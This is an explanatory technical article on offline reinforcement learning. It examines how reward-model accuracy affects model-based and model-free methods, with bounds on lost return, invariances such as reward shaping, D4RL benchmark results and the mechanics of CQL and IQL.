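# How accurate a reward model must be for offline reinforcement learning, model-based and model-free

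## Offline reinforcement learning with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns the best behaviour it can from a fixed record of data collected earlier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as a case where this may be the only option, because hospitals hold many treatment histories and no clinician would let a partly trained program experiment on patients.

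### The decision process and the dataset

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the dynamics (the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state and action), a distribution of starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

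$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now.

The dataset is a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions, which can be a person, a hand-written controller, a half-trained network or a mixture of these. This policy is usually unknown. The data support is the set of states and actions that the dataset covers. In a continuous state space almost no state occurs twice, so "covers" has to mean something like "is close enough to recorded points for a fitted function to be reliable", and the support has no sharp boundary.

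A learned policy can only beat the behaviour policy by acting differently, so the learner has to evaluate actions that are rare or absent in the data. Any function fitted to the data, whether it predicts values, next states or rewards, is then used outside its training examples, where it will be too high in some places and too low in others. Policy optimisation favours actions with high estimated values, so it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. Online training mostly corrects these errors, because the policy tries the overrated action, receives less reward than predicted, and the estimate comes down. Offline, the action is never tried, so the estimate isn't corrected this way. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that ran soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The return rose at first and then fell sharply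 with further training, and adding more data generally did not prevent the fall.

Long episodes amplify the errors of a learner trained on a fixed dataset. Suppose a learner is given the optimal action for every recorded state but still errs at rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training data. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$ if it has only the fixed dataset, and as $H\epsilon$ if it can collect new labels in the states it reaches. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes (one at every step) and the second is 1. This result is about imitation, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward of a state and action. Low error on recorded transitions is weak evidence about the model's error on the states and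 actions that a new policy visits.

### Model-free and model-based methods

Model-free methods learn only from the recorded transitions. Most of them train a value function, which estimates the discounted return that follows an action in a state, and derive the policy from it. Actions missing from the dataset are the main risk, so these methods add some form of pessimism, meaning that they assign low values to poorly covered actions or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the values of actions outside the data, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids evaluating such actions during training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) describes both CQL and an even simpler method, which takes the online algorithm TD3 and adds a term that rewards copying the data.

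Model-based methods also fit a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from a state and action. They use it to generate rollouts (simulated sequences of states, actions and rewards) and train or plan on those. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted policies that could leave the data support because the recorded behaviour is usually not the best available, and the task of interest may differ from the one the data came from. The risk is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this problem particularly severe offline, because no new data can correct the model. To limit it, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, MOReL ends the rollout there with a low reward, and COMBO instead lowers the values of generated states and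 actions.

### When the dataset contains the true reward

If every transition is logged with its true reward, a model-free method needs no reward model. Each update uses the logged $r$, so there is no reward error.

By contrast, a model-based method needs rewards for states and actions outside the dataset, because its rollouts pass through them. MBPO, the online algorithm on which Yu and colleagues built MOPO, fits both its reward model and its dynamics model by supervised learning. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) describes the usual implementation, in which one network predicts both the next state and the reward. Reward errors and dynamics errors then come from the same network and the same data, which makes it hard to tell which kind of error made a policy worse.

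One exception is *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that the reward function is known and notes that it can otherwise be learned from data. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated robot whose reward is a formula written by an engineer, but much less so for a hospital. Even a known formula is applied to predicted states, so an error in the dynamics model can still produce a wrong reward. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods also hard-coded the environment's own rule for when an episode ends, and they call this access unrealistic.

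### When the reward itself has to be learned

In the other setting, the dataset contains states and actions but no rewards, so people supply a weaker signal from which to train a reward model. The signal may be success labels, which mark whether an attempt reached its goal, or expert demonstrations, in which case the reward model can score behaviour by its similarity to the expert's. It may also be preferences, where a person picks the better of two short segments of recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, prefer comparisons because people find them much easier to give than near-optimal demonstrations or numerical rewards.

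To learn from preferences, one needs a link between rewards per step and choices between segments. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model and let $R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ be its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

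If the rewards sum to 3 in $A$ and to 2 in $B$, the probability that the person picks $A$ is $20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4)$, or 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked $A$ and 1.31 if the person picked $B$, so training on a choice of $B$ moves the two sums together much more than training on a choice of $A$ moves them apart. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses the same sum, probability model and loss, with an extra label for indifference.

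The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states that preferences identify rewards only through differences in return. If all segments have the same length, adding any constant to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted preferences. Preferences also only loosely determine how reward is split within a segment. A sum of 3 over three steps may be 1, 1, 1 or 3, 0, 0, and distinguishing these takes many comparisons and a network that happens to generalise well. Scale is better determined, at least when people are a bit inconsistent, since doubling the sums to 6 and 4 raises the predicted probability to 0.88. A reward model can therefore fit the preferences well and still give wrong values for individual steps, and the policy trains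 on those values.

The usual next step after training a reward model is ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the learned reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-stage pipeline as typical of the field, though its own method departs from it. An experiment by Shin and colleagues shows how much the learned reward can contribute. They recorded a simulated point robot travelling between random places in a maze. The human comparisons favoured counter-clockwise laps, and the resulting policy drove such laps even though no recorded segment contained a complete one. The recorded behaviour did not indicate this task, so the information had to come through the reward model.

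Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, give two main reasons why offline preference methods need so many labels: over-optimisation of the learned reward function and a poor choice of which segments to ask about. Some methods, such as the one in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), train the policy directly on preference labels, so they have no reward model whose accuracy could matter.

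When the reward is learned, model-free and model-based methods both depend on the reward model, but they apply it to different transitions. A model-free method needs rewards for the recorded transitions, and in the offline preference setting the labelled segments come from the same dataset. A model-based method also needs rewards for the transitions it generates, which may be far from any segment that a person compared.

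### The D4RL benchmark

Most offline methods report their results on D4RL, a collection of tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues introduced in *D4RL* (2020). Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers run the finished policy. The best-known tasks are three simulated robots that have to move forward: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each of them Fu and colleagues made datasets of differing quality:

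| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions for Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a partly trained policy, from a training run stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything in the training buffer up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | expert data and weaker data in equal amounts | 2,000,000 |

Researchers also use "expert" sets, which contain only the behaviour of a fully trained policy. The original paper describes expert sets for Adroit, a group of tasks in which a simulated hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Researchers also commonly use expert sets for the three walking and hopping robots. In AntMaze, another group of tasks, a four-legged robot moves through mazes and receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so a good policy has to join parts of different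 recorded journeys.

Returns differ in size from task to task, so D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

If a random policy earns 200 and the expert earns 3,200, a policy that earns 1,700 scores 50. Scores can be below 0 or above 100. The formula uses the true return from the simulator, so even a policy trained on a learned or deliberately wrong reward is scored on the real task. This makes the benchmark usable for studying reward error.

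D4RL's original datasets depend on versions of the simulation software that nobody maintains any more, so *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerated many of the tasks on current software. It also released new datasets for the walking and hopping robots, with stronger experts. A score of 100 on Minari's HalfCheetah data means 1.34 times the return of D4RL's expert, and on Walker2d 1.49 times, so scores from the two collections can't be compared directly. Jackson and colleagues warn that even scores within D4RL are often not directly comparable, because many papers tune their settings by running policies in the simulator and differ in how much they do this.

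Younis and colleagues also report baseline scores, all from training on true rewards. On their Walker2d datasets, behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, averages 85.0, against 84.7 for CQL and 86.1 for IQL. Datasets on which a method with no reward does as well as methods with the true one are of little use for studying how accurate a reward must be. The large AntMaze "play" dataset is more informative, because cloning scores 20.0 there and AWAC, another model-free method, scores 86.7. Methods can also differ greatly from each other even when trained on the true reward. On the expert hammer data, IQL scores 133.4 and CQL 0.3. These are means over only three runs, each taken at its best checkpoint, but noise is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Measuring sensitivity to the reward therefore requires comparing each method's score under a learned reward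 with its own score under the true reward, since a raw comparison between CQL and a model-based method would also include differences of this kind.

### The claim about model-based methods

The claim to be tested is that model-based methods need a more accurate reward than model-free methods do. With true logged rewards, this is nearly true by definition, because the model-free method has no reward model that could be wrong. Whether it holds when the reward is learned is an empirical question. The argument for it is that generated transitions take the reward model further from its training data, and the policy is then optimised against the reward model's predictions there, including any errors.

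*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) compared several model designs on image-based control tasks and found that, with a fixed dataset, designs with lower reward prediction error generally scored higher. But those designs may also have been better models in other ways, which could explain their scores. And because the correlation is only among model-based designs, it cannot show that a model-free method would have tolerated the same reward errors better.

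## Which reward errors can change the chosen policy

The accuracy of a reward model usually means its average error on the dataset, because this is easiest to measure offline. It can also mean the average error on the states and actions that the trained policy visits, or how well the learned reward ranks whole policies. Only the last two are directly related to the result, because a policy's return depends only on the rewards for the states and actions it visits, and policy optimisation picks the policy with the highest learned return. An error on recorded transitions therefore does no harm unless it changes which policy ranks first.

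### From reward error to lost return

The link between reward error and return goes through the visitation distribution, which gives how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The discounts $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the whole thing sum to 1. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity that follows from this definition. A policy's return is its average reward under $d^\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$:

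$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)]$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divisor $1 - \gamma$ is 0.01, returns range from 0 to 100, and a policy with an average reward of 0.7 has a return of 70.

The identity holds for the learned reward $\hat r$ too. Subtracting one version from the other gives the amount by which the learned reward misjudges a policy:

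$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)]$$

Let $\epsilon_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|\hat r - r|$ be the reward model's mean absolute error on the state-action pairs that policy $\pi$ visits. The error in the policy's estimated return is at most $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mean absolute error of 0.02 can therefore shift the estimated return by up to 2 points out of 100.

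Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ splits into three differences:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of all policies. The outer brackets are misjudgements of a single policy, so

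$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\epsilon_{\pi^*} + \epsilon_{\hat\pi}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a mean error of 0.02 on both policies, the loss is at most 4 points.

The first bracket is positive only if the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and the last bracket is positive only if it overvalues the chosen policy. Overvaluing the chosen policy is more likely, because the optimiser selects it for its high learned return.

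The bound assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy for the learned reward in the true environment. If the optimiser trains the policy in a learned dynamics model, errors in that model add another term to the bound, as in the analysis in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### From the dataset to the places a policy visits

Nobody can measure $\epsilon_{\hat\pi}$ offline if the policy goes where no one has labelled the reward. At best, researchers can estimate $\epsilon_\mu$, the mean absolute error under the distribution $\mu(s,a)$ of the dataset. The density ratio connects the two:

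$$K = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If $K = 10$, the policy visits no state-action pair more than ten times as often as the data does. Since $d^\pi \le K\mu$, the mean error under the policy satisfies $\epsilon_\pi \le K\epsilon_\mu$. A mean error of 0.02 on the dataset can then be as large as 0.2 under the policy, which raises the bound on the error in its return from 2 points to 20. If the ratio is 10 for both policies, the bound on the loss is 40 points. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this form for finite problems, $2K\epsilon_\mu/(1-\gamma)$, where the bound $K$ on the ratio must hold for both policies at every time step.

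This worst case can happen. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 0.2 on one tenth of the data and exactly right on the rest, for an average error of 0.02. A policy that spends all its time in the bad tenth has a density ratio of at least 10, and its value under the learned reward is off by 20 points. A reward model that is wrong by 0.02 everywhere has the same mean absolute error on the dataset, but its estimate of a policy's value is never off by more than 2 points, however much the policy's visits differ from the data.

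The two errors do differ in root-mean-square error, which is 0.063 for the concentrated error and 0.02 for the even one. The factor is also smaller, because the mean absolute error under the policy is at most $\sqrt{K}$ times the root-mean-square error on the data. The bound is again 20 points for the concentrated error, and 6.3 for the even one. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a bound with the same square root, but it uses the error in the difference between the returns of two recorded trajectories.

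The density ratio is often enormous. According to Gleave and colleagues, it can reach $|S|^2|A|$ in a finite problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, when the data is spread evenly over all combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000, and the dataset error would have to be below 0.000025 for the bound to rule out a misjudgement of 100 points. If the policy visits a transition that the data never includes, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues replace the ratio with a limit on how quickly rewards can change with distance. The bound then depends on how far apart the visited and recorded transitions are.

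Offline theory typically assumes that the ratio is finite for the best policy. Li and colleagues call this assumption by its usual name, single-policy concentrability, and note that in the worst case no method can do without it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend it to rewards learned from preferences in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the policy that the learner is supposed to match, and their lower bounds show that some such coverage is necessary.

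An optimiser may choose a policy that the data hardly covers. Zhan and colleagues address this through pessimism. They keep a set of reward functions that fit the preferences about as well as the best-fitting one, and optimise the policy for the worst case over that set. An accidental overestimate in one of these functions therefore no longer makes a poorly covered policy attractive. The chosen policy's ratio is the relevant one for comparing model-free and model-based methods, because it depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

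### A reward that looks accurate on the wrong data

Gleave and colleagues constructed a reward function to show how badly a dataset average can mislead. In their task, a simulated point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Their "mirage" reward equals the true reward nearly everywhere, but is higher at a distant spot than at the goal. They compared it with reward models trained on true reward labels (regression) or on preferences. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on three datasets, and trained new policies on each reward. Their distance measure, EPIC, removes differences that can't affect the best policy, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

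| Reward used for training | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On expert data the mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, and on random data it looks at least as good as the regression model (the 95% upper limit on its distance is 0.035). Yet the policy trained on it fails completely. The problem is visible only on the mixed data, because the expert's share gets round the wall and the random share strays from the direct path. The policies in this experiment trained online, so they could find the mirage by exploring. An offline policy that stayed close to the expert data would probably never have reached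 it.

In the same experiments, an adversarial method learned two rewards from demonstrations and trained a policy alongside each. Those policies reached returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the result with the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but wrong on those a new policy passes through while learning.

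### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

A small error is sufficient for a good result but not necessary. Let $e = \hat r - r$ be the signed error. For any two policies,

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi_1) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_2) = J_r(\pi_1) - J_r(\pi_2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_1}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_2}}[e]}{1-\gamma}$$

If two policies have true returns of 70 and 60, the learned reward reverses their ranking only when its average error favours the worse policy by more than 0.1 per step. Any error that both policies share cancels out.

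Positive rescaling is the simplest harmless change. If the learned reward is half the true reward everywhere, a policy with an average reward of 0.7 has a mean error of 0.35, and its learned return is 35 points too low, the most the bound allows. But every other policy's return has also halved, so the best policy stays the same and the loss is zero. This holds exactly only for a method that maximises reward alone. If the method also subtracts a penalty of fixed size, halving the reward doubles the penalty's relative weight.

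Another harmless change is potential-based shaping. Choose any bounded function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, the potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps the discounted sum of the additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

since each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In an endless task the first term shrinks to nothing, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policy has no influence over the starting state. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount and the order stays as it was, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A learned reward may pay for each step towards a goal when the true reward pays only on arrival, and still have the same best policy.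 Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it with its converse: apart from rescaling and constants, no other change is safe in every environment.

More changes to the reward are safe if the environment is fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that one can move reward between the possible next states of an action, so long as the action's expected reward under the true transition probabilities stays the same. A reward model that takes only $s$ and $a$ as input can include shaping only by averaging $\gamma\Phi(s')$ over the next states that occur in the real environment. An inaccurate dynamics model generates next states with different potentials, so the shaping terms no longer cancel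 exactly in its rollouts. This type of error can therefore be harmless on recorded transitions but do some damage in generated ones.

A reward model can also rank every outcome correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that yields +11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better, at +0.5 on average. If the learned reward for the win is +9, all three outcomes are still in the right order, so comparisons between single outcomes would not reveal the error if the answers had no noise. But the risky action is then worth −0.5 on average, and the best policy under the learned reward chooses the safe action.

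In all of these cases, a large or invisible error has an unexpected effect on the loss, which raises the question of whether a better measure could bound the loss from both above and below. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on the loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the policy does, and the reward depends only on the state, all policies earn the same return and even a terrible reward model causes no loss. *STARC* (2023) also objects that their upper bound limits the absolute loss, while what matters is the loss relative to what the policy could have gained. Losing 4 points is minor if policies' returns range from 0 to 100, but if they range from 48 to 52, it means ending up with the worst policy.

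### Constants, and episodes that end early

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount, but it can if episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal in ten steps has a return of −9.6, and wandering forever has a return of −100. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to +9.6 and +100, so the best policy now avoids the goal.

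In an endless task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with the potential $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, which doesn't change the best policy. When an episode stops after $n$ steps, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is left over, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as what changes the best policy. Setting the potential to zero in terminal states removes the term, but this constant potential is zero only if $c$ is zero.

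Preferences between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, so a reward model that fits them perfectly may still be useless for a task where episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues report catastrophically poor results in such grid tasks, with both synthetic and human preferences, when they didn't correct for the constant. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) instead describes extending each finished episode with steps that stay in the final state and earn 0, which gives the learned reward a fixed zero point.

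In D4RL, Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, whereas HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length. Adding the same error to every reward could therefore ruin a policy for Hopper but have no effect on one for HalfCheetah. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a policy for a simulated pendulum that received a penalty at every step learned to end the episode to avoid further penalties. A bonus for each step survived reduces this problem. A bias toward shorter or longer episodes can also make a bad reward model look good. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small test tasks, one with a reward of +1 everywhere and the other with −1 everywhere, and an algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well on the second through that tendency alone. Similarly, a constant positive reward on Hopper favours staying upright even though it contains no information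 about the task.

### Independent noise and systematic error

Suppose each recorded reward has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. A network fitted to these labels averages over similar transitions, so 100 of them reduce the error to about 0.02. Only the expected reward of each state and action affects the return, so this noise does no harm once enough data averages it out. Now suppose the labels are 0.2 too high whenever the robot moves fast. A larger dataset only makes the network reproduce this error more accurately, and a policy that always moves fast looks 20 points better than it is.

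Once training ends, though, the remaining noise is fixed. If the network overrates a state by 0.2, it does so at every visit, and a policy that stays there collects the error at each step. Optimisation also favours overrated states and actions. Among 100 equally good actions whose learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest learned reward will be about 0.5 too high on average, and among 10,000 about 0.77. The more states and actions a method can choose from, the larger the errors it will find, even if the reward model's average error stays the same.

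### Accuracy and the speed of training

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In their setting, the reward model scores whole answers, and training raises the probability of high-scoring ones. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, and reward variance as how widely its scores spread over the answers that the language model is likely to give. If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the language model, even if it ranks them correctly. The lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

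In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five less accurate ones on labels it produced. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. With all scores on a common scale, this sixth model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. When they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each, the true reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models increased the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

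The less accurate models raise the true reward faster at first, but with longer training it levels off sooner under them and may fall. Their advantage also depends on how the reward is used. If the language model generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Razin and colleagues trained by online policy gradient, with the language model producing new answers throughout, so their result is relevant to how accuracy should be defined but doesn't favour either model-free or model-based offline methods.

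In their measurements, accuracy also depended on the test data. The reward model trained only on answers from an existing dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset, the best of the five, but on only 59% of pairs from the language model being trained, the worst of the five. The one trained only on the language model's own answers was right on 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs. Razin and colleagues found that training worked badly with reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the language model's own answers, and that it tended to raise the learned reward at the expense of the true one.

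## How CQL and IQL use the reward

CQL and IQL use rewards only for recorded transitions, so a reward model that is accurate on the dataset can be wrong elsewhere without harming them. Both methods derive their policy from a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. They differ in how they handle actions that aren't in the data.

### CQL step by step

The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of what comes next. For a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, CQL turns this into a training target:

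$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function, and the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$ is the Bellman error. The next state $s'$ comes from the data, but the current policy chooses $a'$, which may not be in the data. If $\bar Q$ overestimates the value of that action, the target is too high, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

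Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a second term to the loss. With $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy and $D$ for the dataset, CQL minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the highest Q-values, whether or not their actions were recorded. The term after the minus sign raises the Q-values of recorded actions. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in the data, but only the first applies to unrecorded actions, so it lowers their Q-values. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

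Each training step takes a batch of recorded transitions, computes the targets and updates $Q$ by gradient descent on the whole loss. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for randomness. When actions are continuous, Kumar and colleagues estimate the sum from ten random actions and ten of the policy's own actions in each state. The estimate uses the Q-values of these twenty actions but not their rewards. CQL does not constrain the policy directly, so it can keep the policy near the data only through the Q-values.

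### IQL step by step

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removes the unrecorded action $a'$ from the target. IQL trains a separate state value $V(s)$ to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in a state, and uses $V(s')$ in place of $\bar Q(s',a')$.

It fits $V$ by expectile regression. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors and so predicts the mean. Expectile regression weights errors by their sign:

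$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = \bar Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, an action better than $V(s)$ gets weight 0.7 in the fit and a worse one gets 0.3, so $V(s)$ ends up above the mean Q-value. If a state has two equally common actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, $V(s)$ is 0.7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.9 at $\tau = 0.9$. If only one recorded action in ten has a Q-value of 1 and the rest have 0, $V(s)$ is 0.21 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking and hopping robots and 0.9 for AntMaze, where the policy has to combine parts of different trajectories.

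The Q-function then learns from the recorded reward and the value of the recorded next state:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

This squared-error loss is symmetric so that it averages over outcomes. An upper expectile taken over whole targets would also favour actions that had lucky outcomes.

The last step copies recorded actions with unequal weights. IQL maximises

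$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big], \qquad A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the state value. A $\beta$ near zero gives plain behavioural cloning, and a large $\beta$ gives a policy that takes almost only the best recorded action. Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100 and use the lower of two Q-networks to limit overestimation. The policy has no influence on $Q$ or $V$, so it can train afterwards. Newer methods still build on this design. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses the same value training, again with the lower of two Q-networks, to guide a different type of policy.

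### The reward is a label on recorded transitions

CQL and IQL each use the reward in only one place, as the $r$ in the target for a recorded state and action. A reward model can therefore label the whole dataset before training and isn't needed again. For Hopper's medium dataset, this takes a million predictions. The reward model's errors on state-action pairs outside the dataset don't affect training.

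How well the reward model generalises still matters. When the reward comes from preferences, people have usually compared only a small share of the segments, and the model has to extend their judgements to the rest of the dataset. CQL never uses a reward for an unrecorded action, but it does use Q-values for such actions, which the network extrapolates from the labelled ones. If the labels overrate fast movement, the network may assign high values to even faster movement that nobody recorded. CQL's regulariser works against this, but how well depends on $\alpha$. IQL avoids the problem during value training because it evaluates only recorded actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that an offline method can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

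In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (2022), Fu, Wu and Boulet tested how closely offline RL policies stay to the data. They trained an ensemble of dynamics models on each D4RL dataset and treated high disagreement among the models as a sign that an action was unfamiliar. CQL, IQL and TD3 with a cloning term mostly chose actions with low disagreement, while the model-based method COMBO sometimes took riskier ones. On the medium HalfCheetah data, COMBO picked the best action of the five policies compared in 41% of states and the worst in 33%. CQL picked the best in 11% and the worst in 16%. All of these policies trained on the true reward, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect of reward errors.

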